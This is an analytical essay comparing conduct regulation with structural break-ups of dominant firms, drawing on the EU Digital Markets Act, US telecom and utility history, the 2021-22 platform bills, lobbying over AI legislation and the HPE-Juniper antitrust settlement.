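Apple announced in January 2024 that it would allow other app stores and payment systems in the EU. But it attached a "Core Technology Fee" of €0.50 for each first annual installation of an app beyond the first million. The developer of a free app with 10 million first annual installations would have owed €4.5 million a year, even if the app earned nothing. The fee made rival stores unattractive to developers whose popular free apps could have brought users to those stores.

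In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting links to offers outside its store. Apple relaxed the restrictions but added an initial acquisition fee and a store services fee with several tiers. Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026) reports that whenever the EU made Apple open up, Apple introduced new terms that let it keep some control.

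In August 2026 Apple (2026) announced a single set of terms, which it said resolved its disagreements with the Commission over business terms and alternative distribution. The terms took effect on October 1.

| How the customer buys | Standard commission | Commission in Apple's programs for small and certain other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's payment system | 26% | 15% |
| Another payment system inside the app | 20% | 10% |
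| A link to a website | 15% | 10% |
| An app from outside the App Store | 5% | 5% |

These terms are an improvement for some developers. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Apple caves on EU App Store fees to end the DMA fight* that the standard rate used to be 30%, and a free app no longer owes anything for its installations. If a payment company charges 5% of each sale, a developer on standard terms would pay 20% in total on a linked purchase, less than Apple's 26%. But a developer in one of the programs would pay 15% either way and gain nothing by using a link. Apple says the vast majority of developers pay 15% when they use its payment system, so for many of them the right to link may not be worth using.

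Alex Moore of the campaign group Open Web Advocacy objected that Apple still collects 5% from apps in competing stores, but Paulo Trezentos, who runs the rival store Aptoide, thought the end of the installation fee could make competition fairer. Wolters Kluwer's *Progress at the Expense of Accountability* criticizes the Commission for compromising with Apple and Meta. A compromise ends the dispute sooner than years of litigation would, but gatekeepers also learn that they can start with a weak offer and bargain from there.

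Meta responded to the rules on personal data by offering Facebook and Instagram users a choice between letting it combine their data for personalized ads and paying for a subscription. The Commission found that this didn't give users the choice the Act requires and fined Meta €200 million in April 2025. Since January 2026 Meta has also offered a free version with ads that are less personalized.

That option could matter a great deal. At some gatekeepers, more than 45% of users withhold consent to combining their data, and the refusal rate reaches 90% on some consent screens, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026). But Meta introduced the option almost two years after the duty took effect.

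Some formal compliance is less visible, because a firm can set up a request procedure without opening its system. Gatekeepers have set up procedures for companies that want their products to work with a phone's operating system. Alphabet had received 57 public requests by March 2026 but hadn't released anything in response. Apple received 102 between May and December 2025 and has released solutions in response to 22 requests. Some of the others may have been unreasonable or difficult.

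A gatekeeper can also withhold a product. Apple has kept some new iPhone features out of the EU and blamed the Digital Markets Act, and Euronews' *The EU’s DMA* (2026) covers complaints about delayed features. Withholding features is legal, and it puts pressure on regulators because their own citizens miss out.

### What the Act has changed so far

The best evidence concerns the screens that ask phone users to pick a browser. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compared daily use of Mozilla's Firefox in the 27 EU countries and 43 other countries from 2022 to 2025. From 15 months after the rule took effect, Firefox use in the EU was 113% higher on iPhones and 12% higher on Android phones than the comparison would predict.

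A rule's effect depends greatly on how a firm carries it out, as the difference between iPhones and Android phones shows. Apple showed the browser choice screen to existing iPhone users when they opened Safari. On Android, the screen appeared mainly on new phones, and Google's Chrome usually kept its place at the bottom of the home screen even if the user chose another browser.

Apple also improved its screen. At first users could press "Not Now", but Apple removed that option in a software update in December 2024, after the Commission opened an investigation. The estimates imply that Firefox use on iPhones was about 59% above the predicted level in the tenth month of the rule, around the time of the update, and about 99% above it four months later. Other factors may have contributed, but the timing suggests the change made a substantial difference.

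Mozilla supplied the data, and two of the researchers work there. A more important limitation is that the study covers only Firefox, which few people use on their phones. If 10 out of 1,000 iPhone users had Firefox, an increase of 113% would bring the number to about 21, which would hardly change the market.

This helps explain the small effects found in *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)* (Vasquez Duque, 2025), which estimated that the Act reduced Google's share of searches by less than 1% and Chrome's share of browsing by less than 2.5%. Earlier choice screens in Europe, for browsers on Windows and search engines on Android, had similarly small effects. Chrome's share is an imperfect measure because a choice screen on iPhones, where Safari is the default, could help Chrome. The estimates also predate the later part of the rise in Firefox use. Still, the two studies are compatible, because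 choice screens can help a small browser a lot without threatening the market leader.

The evidence on app stores is thinner. Several rival stores now operate on iPhones, but the European Commission says public data on how many people use them are hard to obtain. Epic reported that the share of users who gave up while trying to install its store fell from 65% to 25% after Apple simplified the process in July 2025. Epic has an interest in the dispute, but this result is partly favorable to Apple.

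None of these figures measures prices. Apple's lower EU commissions started only in October 2026, and even if developers pay less, they may keep the savings.

By April 2026 the Commission had opened seven non-compliance cases. Two had led to fines, one had ended when Apple changed its design, and four were still open. In its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2026), the Commission calls the Act "fit for purpose" but acknowledges that it hasn't reached its full potential and that some gatekeepers' approaches may delay or limit compliance. Howell, in *The EU's Marking of Its Own Digital Markets Act Homework Found Wanting* (2026), objects that the Commission was judging its own work. The digital rights group EDRi, in *If the DMA is fit for purpose why are the gatekeepers winning?* (2026), blames weak enforcement and political interference rather than the law itself.

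### The network-sharing rules of 1996

Congress passed the Telecommunications Act of 1996 to create competition in local telephone service, which the break-up of AT&T had left as a monopoly. The act required local phone companies to lease parts of their networks to new rivals at prices based on cost. For instance, a rival could lease just the line to a customer's home and connect it to its own equipment.

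Congress left the FCC to decide how to calculate the cost and which parts the companies had to lease. The FCC based the price on what an efficient new network would cost rather than on what the companies had spent. Suppose the line to a home cost the local company $20 a month, but an efficient new one would cost $12. A rival charges each customer $30 a month and spends $10 of that on everything except the line. If it leases the line for $12, it makes $8 a month, but at $20 it makes nothing.

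Both sides had a serious argument. The local companies said they would stop investing if rivals could lease their networks for less than the networks had cost to build. The rivals said that if prices were based on what the local companies had spent, rivals would have to pay for the monopolists' inefficiency.

The local companies and several states challenged the FCC's August 1996 order in court within weeks. An appeals court suspended the pricing rules that October. In 1999 the Supreme Court ruled that the FCC could set the pricing method but hadn't properly justified its list of parts to lease. The Court didn't uphold the method itself until 2002, almost six years after the FCC adopted it.

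The local companies were entitled to sue, and they were partly right about the law. But their lawsuits left new rivals unsure what they could lease and at what price, which made it harder to plan a business or raise money.

Some companies also performed badly in ways that a price formula couldn't address. A rival can't serve new customers until the local company processes its orders. In late 1999 rivals in New York complained that Verizon's predecessor, Bell Atlantic, was failing to fill many of their orders. After regulators stepped in, the company paid $10 million to the rivals and $3 million to the federal government. When a customer of one rival brought an antitrust suit over the same failures, the Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that breaking the sharing rules wasn't in itself an antitrust violation. It noted that regulators had been able to deal with the problem.

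The FCC began to loosen its leasing rules in 2003, when it exempted most new fiber lines to homes. In 2004 an appeals court struck down the rules for leasing switches, the equipment that routes calls, and that December the FCC voted to phase out the duty to lease them for service to homes and small businesses. Without that duty, rivals could no longer lease a complete service at regulated prices. AT&T, which depended on such leases to sell local service, had already stopped seeking new residential customers.

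The rules brought in new competitors, whose share of US telephone lines rose from less than 5% at the end of 1999 to more than 18% at the end of 2004. They served more than half of those lines using leased parts of the old networks, and much of this competition existed only because of the leases. Cable and wireless companies, which had their own networks, posed a more durable challenge.

Economists disagree about how cheap leases affected investment. Crandall and others argued that they discouraged rivals from building their own networks. Other economists found that competition from rivals pushed the local companies to invest more. Each side in the dispute paid for some of this research. Researchers can compare states with different lease prices, but states may have set low prices where competition was already weak. The telecommunications boom and its collapse after 2000 also make the national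 figures hard to interpret.

The 1996 experience shows that sharing rules are vulnerable when regulators have to set many prices, the companies can challenge each decision, and rivals depend on the regulator not to change course. It doesn't show that such rules can't work.

### When rules work

A much more successful rule in the same law required local phone companies to offer number portability, which lets customers keep their phone number when they switch companies. The FCC applied a similar duty to wireless companies.

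Number portability is easy to check because customers notice immediately if their number doesn't work with the new company, and that company has a strong reason to complain. Phone companies look up which company serves each number in shared databases run by an independent administrator, so the old company doesn't have to hand over its network or agree on a price for access to it.

Even so, wireless companies won several postponements of the rule. The FCC originally told them to offer portability by 1999, but it didn't begin until November 2003. A company could also have kept customers by making transfers slow. In 2009 the FCC addressed this for simple transfers from landlines by cutting the time limit from four business days to one.

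Penalties can also discourage delay. The Digital Markets Act lets the Commission impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily revenue until it complies. The firm in the earlier example earned $40 million a month from its fee, or about $1.3 million a day, so a daily penalty above that amount would have made it cheaper to comply immediately. Daily penalties work only after the regulator has decided what compliance means, so they are much more useful for a clear rule than for a vague one.

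Simple rules also have drawbacks. A ban on any commission for linked purchases may deny Apple payment for services that developers use. No simple rule exists for some problems, such as unfair ranking of search results.

### Do firms evade break-ups too?

Firms have evaded structural orders as well. In 1892 the Ohio Supreme Court ordered Standard Oil's Ohio company to leave the trust through which Rockefeller and his associates ran the business. The trust announced that it would dissolve, but the same small group kept control of the separate companies through its shares in them. In 1899 the group recombined the companies under a holding company in New Jersey, where the law was more favorable. The federal government did not win the order that split them up until 1911.

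This was a replacement practice, with a holding company in place of a trust. A modern order can guard against it by barring common control and future mergers, but those terms are conduct rules, and firms can test their limits too. In 1993 Judge Greene's court convicted NYNEX, one of the regional companies from the AT&T break-up, of criminal contempt for breaking the ban on information services. An appeals court overturned the conviction because the ban wasn't clear enough to support it.

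Evading a break-up is usually harder to hide than evading a conduct rule. The public can see a merger or a new holding company, but may not see a change to a fee formula or a search algorithm. A completed separation also puts the businesses under managers who no longer share the old firm's interests, unless the same shareholders control both. The risk of evasion is therefore greatest before and during the separation, when the old owner can still choose weak assets for the new company or delay the transfer.

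But a vertical break-up wouldn't necessarily have prevented the disputes described here. If Apple had to sell its App Store, the new owner would still want to collect a commission and would have the same reason as Apple to discourage links to cheaper payment systems. An independent iPhone company might let in more app stores, because cheaper apps would make its phones more attractive. Or it might sell one store the exclusive right to be on its phones, and a court would then need to write a rule against that.

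## Does lobbying weaken rules more than break-ups?

Detailed rules give lobbyists more chances to win small exceptions than a plain order to separate two businesses does. But a break-up order gives the firm more reason to fight, and several firms have escaped a break-up or had it scaled back after lobbying. The record doesn't show that break-ups are safer from lobbying overall, and it rarely proves that lobbying decided the outcome.

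### Why rules might be easier to weaken

The economist George Stigler argued that industries generally get the regulation they want, and that governments run it mainly for the industry's benefit. Economists call this capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his 1971 article.

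The theory starts from a difference in how much each side stands to gain or lose. Suppose a rule would move $1 billion a year from one company to 250 million consumers. Each consumer would gain $4 a year, too little to justify an evening reading a bill, while the company could spend $100 million a year fighting the rule and still be $900 million a year better off if it won. Stigler also drew on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups organize more easily than large, scattered ones (ProMarket (2021) traces the connection).

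Technical detail adds to the company's advantage. Its lobbyists can ask for a narrower definition or a later deadline, and few outsiders will notice. Suppose a law has 20 important provisions and the company has a 10% chance of weakening each one. The chance that it weakens at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. With only three such provisions, it is about 27%.

Break-ups seem less vulnerable to lobbying than conduct rules. *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (Khan, 2019), written before Khan chaired the FTC, proposed reviving rules that keep a dominant platform out of the businesses that depend on it. Congress and regulators had imposed similar separations on railroads, banks and television networks, and Khan lists ease of administration among their goals. Her point about administration is mainly that regulators struggle to supervise a firm that knows more than they do, but it extends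 to lobbying, because a rule that needs little supervision leaves fewer decisions to influence.

The legal scholar Tim Wu argues in *The Curse of Bigness* (2018) that concentration in a market also produces political power, because a few large firms can agree on political goals more easily than a hundred small ones. If Wu is right, a break-up could also reduce later lobbying.

People who fear capture don't necessarily support break-ups, however. In a paper for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, Lambert argues that permanent agency oversight of platforms would be especially vulnerable to capture, but his preferred alternative is ordinary antitrust lawsuits.

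Stigler's theory is also too sweeping. An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as perhaps the theory's most notable weakness, and the economist Sam Peltzman has proposed a less absolute version. Peltzman accepts that regulations such as drug testing requirements can do good on balance and still protect large firms, because those firms can afford to comply (Conversable Economist, 2022). A detailed rule for platforms could have the same side effect unless it exempted smaller companies.

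The argument also leaves out how much more a firm stands to lose from a break-up. Suppose a rule would cost a company $2 billion and a break-up would cost it $20 billion. Spending $50 million on lobbying is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of the rule by more than 2.5 percentage points, or the chance of the break-up by more than 0.25 points. So the company has fewer details to attack in a break-up but will pay much more to prevent it.

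### How Congress broke up the utility groups

The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 is the best example of a structural law that survived a huge lobbying campaign. By the early 1930s, a handful of holding companies controlled most of the country's privately owned electric power through long chains of ownership. An investor who owned just over half of one company, which owned just over half of the next, and so on down to a utility four levels below, could control the utility with a stake of only about 6%. Many holding companies also charged their own utilities inflated fees, which state regulators could do little about. Samuel Insull's group collapsed in 1932 and ruined many small investors.

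President Franklin Roosevelt wanted a bill that would abolish utility holding companies that couldn't justify their existence. Opponents called this provision the "death sentence". The industry spent more than $1 million fighting it and sent Congress huge numbers of letters and telegrams. A Senate inquiry led by Hugo Black found that utility agents had sent many of the telegrams in the names of people who knew nothing about them.

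The Senate kept the death sentence by a single vote in June 1935, but the House rejected it by 216 to 146. Under the compromise that became law, a holding company could keep one integrated utility system. It could also keep nearby systems that would lose substantial economies by operating alone, as long as the whole group wasn't too large for effective local management. The Act generally limited groups to two levels of holding companies above a utility.

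The industry had therefore won exceptions to a structural law, much as firms win exceptions to conduct rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had to decide for each group which systems belonged together and which cost savings were substantial.

The break-ups took a long time. Most of the large groups refused even to register until the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1938, and the Court didn't uphold the main break-up provisions until 1946. The SEC finished most of the work by the early 1950s. Between 1938 and 1958, the number of registered holding companies fell from 216 to 18.

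The Act clearly achieved its main structural aim, since the long chains disappeared and most of the surviving utilities were regional companies that state regulators could supervise. Its effect on customers is much less clear. Electricity became cheaper for decades, but power plants were also becoming far more efficient, and because the law covered the whole country, there is no obvious comparison group. Congress repealed the Act in 2005. Utilities had lobbied for repeal, but the SEC had also recommended it, so it is hard to blame lobbying alone.

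The strongest version of the bill failed in 1935 even though political conditions were unusually favorable. The country was in a depression, Insull had made the industry notorious, and Roosevelt's party had enormous majorities in both houses.

### The platform bills of 2021 and 2022

In June 2021 the House Judiciary Committee approved several bills aimed at large technology companies, including both conduct and structural measures. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, the conduct bill against self-preferencing, passed by 24 to 20, and the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, the structural bill, passed by 21 to 20.

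The conduct bill got further than the structural bill, which never got a committee vote in the Senate. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved its own version of the conduct bill by 16 to 6 in January 2022. Two weeks later it approved the Open App Markets Act by 20 to 2. That bill would have stopped the largest app stores from requiring developers to use their payment systems, and would have made Apple and Google allow outside app stores. The full Senate could then have voted on both bills, but Majority Leader Chuck Schumer never scheduled a vote, and they expired in January 2023.

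Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and their trade groups spent almost $95 million on lobbying between the start of 2021 and September 2022, by Bloomberg's count at the time, and opponents of the bills spent tens of millions more on advertising. The lobbying figure covers every subject the companies lobbied on, from taxes to immigration, because US disclosure forms don't divide spending by bill. Changes from year to year don't show how much went toward the bills either. Apple's reported spending rose from about $6.5 million in 2021 to $9.4 million in 2022, but Meta's fell slightly.

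Senators amended the self-preferencing bill several times. They added a threshold based on worldwide users, so that the bill could cover foreign-owned platforms such as TikTok. They also excluded internet service providers and gave platforms more room to defend a practice as necessary for privacy or security. These changes fit the capture argument, but some of them answered objections that were reasonable regardless of who raised them, such as the concern that the bill could force a phone maker to admit malicious software.

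The bills may also have failed for other reasons. In June 2022 four Democratic senators asked for changes to the self-preferencing bill because they feared that officials could use it to punish platforms for removing hate speech or misinformation. Some of the bill's Republican supporters disliked such removals and opposed the changes. Schumer reportedly doubted that the bill had the 60 votes it needed, although its sponsors insisted that it did. The Senate also had little time left before the midterm elections. Lobbying could have contributed to any of these problems, since the companies promoted the same objections, but some senators would have objected anyway.

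The break-up bill was shorter than the conduct bill but did worse, so the two bills don't show that simplicity protects a structural law from lobbying. The break-up bill was also more radical, so it might have done worse even without lobbying. Congress did pass two simple antitrust measures in December 2022, but neither threatened a platform's business model. One raised fees for large mergers, and the other helped state attorneys general keep their cases in the courts they choose.

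### What studies of lobbying can measure

Comparing heavily lobbied bills with other bills can be misleading because companies don't choose their lobbying targets at random. If a company fights only the bills most likely to pass, those bills may still pass more often than the rest, making its lobbying look useless even if it stopped some of them. Lobbying can also appear to have killed a bill that would have failed anyway.

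Karam Kang tried to avoid this problem in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) by using a statistical model of how companies decide what to spend on lobbying. Kang estimated from energy legislation in 2007 and 2008 that lobbying had a statistically significant but very small effect on the chance that a policy became law. The average return on lobbying spending was still more than 130%, because the policies were worth so much to the companies.

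This fits the $20 billion example well, since a tiny change in the odds can justify a large lobbying budget. But the result depends on the model, and it concerns whether policies passed, while the argument for break-ups is largely about quiet changes to the wording of policies. It also doesn't compare structural laws with conduct rules.

Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti tested something closer to Wu's claim in *Political Power and Market Power* (2021). They found that US firms tended to spend more on lobbying after mergers between 1999 and 2017. The mergers may not have caused the increase, since growing firms might have lobbied more anyway. The finding also doesn't show that splitting a firm would reverse the effect. The seven regional companies created by the AT&T break-up spent years lobbying Congress to lift the restrictions on them.

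### How AI companies are shaping AI law

Congress is writing technical safety rules for AI, and the companies it wants to regulate are helping with the text. These rules aren't antitrust remedies, but they show how a firm can influence details that most voters will never read.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had been circulating a confidential draft bill to a small number of congressional offices when Politico published it on October 16, 2026. The draft required outside evaluators to assess the most advanced AI models, and it would have let the Commerce Department seek to block a dangerous one. Its opponents objected to the conditions attached to those powers:

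- **Who checks the models.** Evaluators could certify themselves, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. AI companies could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).
- **Which dangers count.** The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
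- **Who decides.** The department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would cause, but the draft contained no matching duty to weigh the harm of leaving it available.
- **Which laws survive.** The draft would have overridden several state laws on advanced AI without letting the department write stronger standards later.

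Small clauses such as the payment term can matter a lot. Even if an evaluator's fee doesn't depend on the result of one audit, the company can still hire someone else for the next. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

Some limits on the scope of such rules are easier to defend. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company's public proposals from June would cover only developers that exceed thresholds for computing power and for either AI revenue or research spending. The rules would apply to perhaps five companies, including Anthropic. Small developers would avoid costs they could hardly bear, the problem Peltzman identified. The original FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill, also varied its requirements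 with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft by saying that policymakers had wanted to see the company's published proposals written as a bill (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). This is a normal reason for a company to write legislative text, and lawmakers need technical help. But the company also promised to revise the section on state laws. In December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that the section had been too broad and said that federal rules should mainly set a minimum, according to 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026). He also said he hadn't read the draft (EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework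 Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026)).

The draft's effect on Congress is hard to establish. Newsquawk (2026) carried a headline, citing unnamed sources, that attributed a delay in a bipartisan Senate bill to disagreements with Anthropic. If that is right, the company had a good deal of influence over the bill. But *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three major proposals under consideration in early December would give the government power to block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws. None had become law. The backlash may have made weaker terms harder to propose, though a summer of serious AI incidents had already increased support for regulation.

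The companies also disagree with each other, which Stigler's simplest model doesn't allow for. In February Anthropic gave $20 million to a group supporting candidates who favor AI safety rules, while a rival group planned to spend $125 million on candidates who favor lighter regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). None of the three bills is a break-up bill, so we can't tell from this episode whether one would have fared better.

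### The ITT settlement and the Tunney Act

Firms can also lobby the officials who enforce the law, and break-ups have been very vulnerable to this. The Defense Department helped AT&T keep Western Electric in 1956, and the Justice Department stopped trying to split Microsoft after a change of administration, though it also had to consider an appeals ruling.

Congress acted because of a case against ITT, a conglomerate that had acquired the Hartford Fire Insurance Company. The Nixon administration had challenged the acquisition, but in 1971 it agreed to let ITT keep Hartford if it sold several smaller businesses. At Senate hearings the following year, witnesses and senators discussed allegations that ITT had offered to help pay for the Republican National Convention in return for the settlement.

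A White House tape from April 1971 is direct evidence of political interference. It recorded President Nixon ordering a senior Justice Department official to drop an appeal in a related ITT case, although Nixon backed down two days later. The evidence that the convention money bought the settlement is less clear. The department also had ordinary reasons to settle, including the risk of losing in court, and some officials worried that a forced sale of Hartford would hurt ITT's shareholders.

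Congress responded in 1974 with the Tunney Act, which covers settlements of the federal government's civil antitrust cases. The Justice Department must publish a proposed settlement, explain it, describe the alternatives it considered and allow 60 days for comments. The company must disclose its contacts with officials about the settlement, except those solely between its lawyers in the case and the Justice Department. A judge then decides whether the settlement is in the public interest. The Act is meant to limit the kind of capture that depends on secrecy.

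### The Hewlett Packard Enterprise settlement

The merger of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and Juniper Networks was the Act's hardest recent test. The two companies were the second- and third-largest US suppliers of wireless networks for large organizations, and together with Cisco they held more than 70% of the market. The Justice Department sued to block the $14 billion deal in January 2025, then settled that June, less than two weeks before trial.

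A group of states obtained testimony and emails about the negotiations. Judge Casey Pitts of the US District Court for the Northern District of California summarized this evidence in the *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) and noted that neither HPE nor the department meaningfully contested the states' account.

In January 2025, HPE hired three people with ties to the administration to promote the deal. By May, officials in the department's Antitrust Division were insisting on a large divestiture that included the part of Juniper that competed most directly with HPE. HPE refused, and on June 4 it offered to license some of Juniper's software and sell Instant On, a smaller HPE business whose products critics said were designed for small companies. The division's leaders rejected that offer.

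HPE then went to more senior officials. One of its lobbyists and an executive met the department's chief of staff on June 18, and within ten days the department had accepted roughly what HPE had offered on June 4. HPE also sent the department a draft of the public statement explaining the settlement, and the department used it with few significant changes.

Roger Alford, a senior official in the division, testified that its head, Gail Slater, had told him about a threat from the lobbyist Mike Davis. Davis allegedly said he would "destroy" Slater's job unless she approved a settlement. The department fired Alford and another official that July, citing insubordination. Slater left in February 2026.

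HPE gave a more innocent explanation. It said that one of the division's officials had seemed ready to settle in April, that the division kept changing its mind, and that the merger would help national security. Companies are entitled to appeal to an official's superiors.

This is much better evidence of influence than a spending total, because the same department took two different positions within a few weeks and the records show who spoke to whom in between. Lobbying very probably changed who made the decision and what they accepted. But the public might not have got the larger divestiture even without the lobbying. The division's staff may have advised against suing, the companies' market shares were fairly low for a merger challenge, and HPE had said it would never agree to that sale. Without a settlement, HPE might have won at trial and sold nothing. Intelligence officials also supported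 the merger, though HPE's representatives had lobbied them as well.

The settlement also weakens the claim that structural remedies are hard to dilute. It included a divestiture, but of a different business from the one the division wanted sold, and the choice of business is as technical a question as any clause in a conduct decree. *It's final! Judge says HPE's Juniper acquisition is complete* (Cooney, 2026) reports that Pitts suggested at a hearing in March 2026 that the concessions might have been designed to "create the appearance" of a structural fix.

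Pitts approved the settlement on August 12 anyway. He found that HPE had failed to disclose several meetings with officials, and that the department had failed to disclose alternatives it had considered. But he thought that the government could easily have lost at trial, and that others might be able to use the divested assets to compete. The department could also have dropped the case if he had refused. MLex's *'Politically motivated charade' on HPE-Juniper should end now, US DOJ official says* (2026) reports that a department official called the states' challenge a "politically motivated charade" and said no customer had objected. A critic in The Sling argued that Pitts had misunderstood the Act, because evidence of corruption should count when a judge decides what is in the public interest.

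The judge's concern about a dropped case reflects a limit of the Act that better disclosure can't fix. A court can reject a weak settlement, but it can't make the department continue the lawsuit (Kowarski, Eichelberger and May, 2026, *HPE settlement judge cites limited power to shape US DOJ antitrust settlements*). State attorneys general can provide a stronger check if they bring their own case, as they did against Live Nation, because a company that has persuaded the department to settle still has to face plaintiffs who never agreed to the terms.
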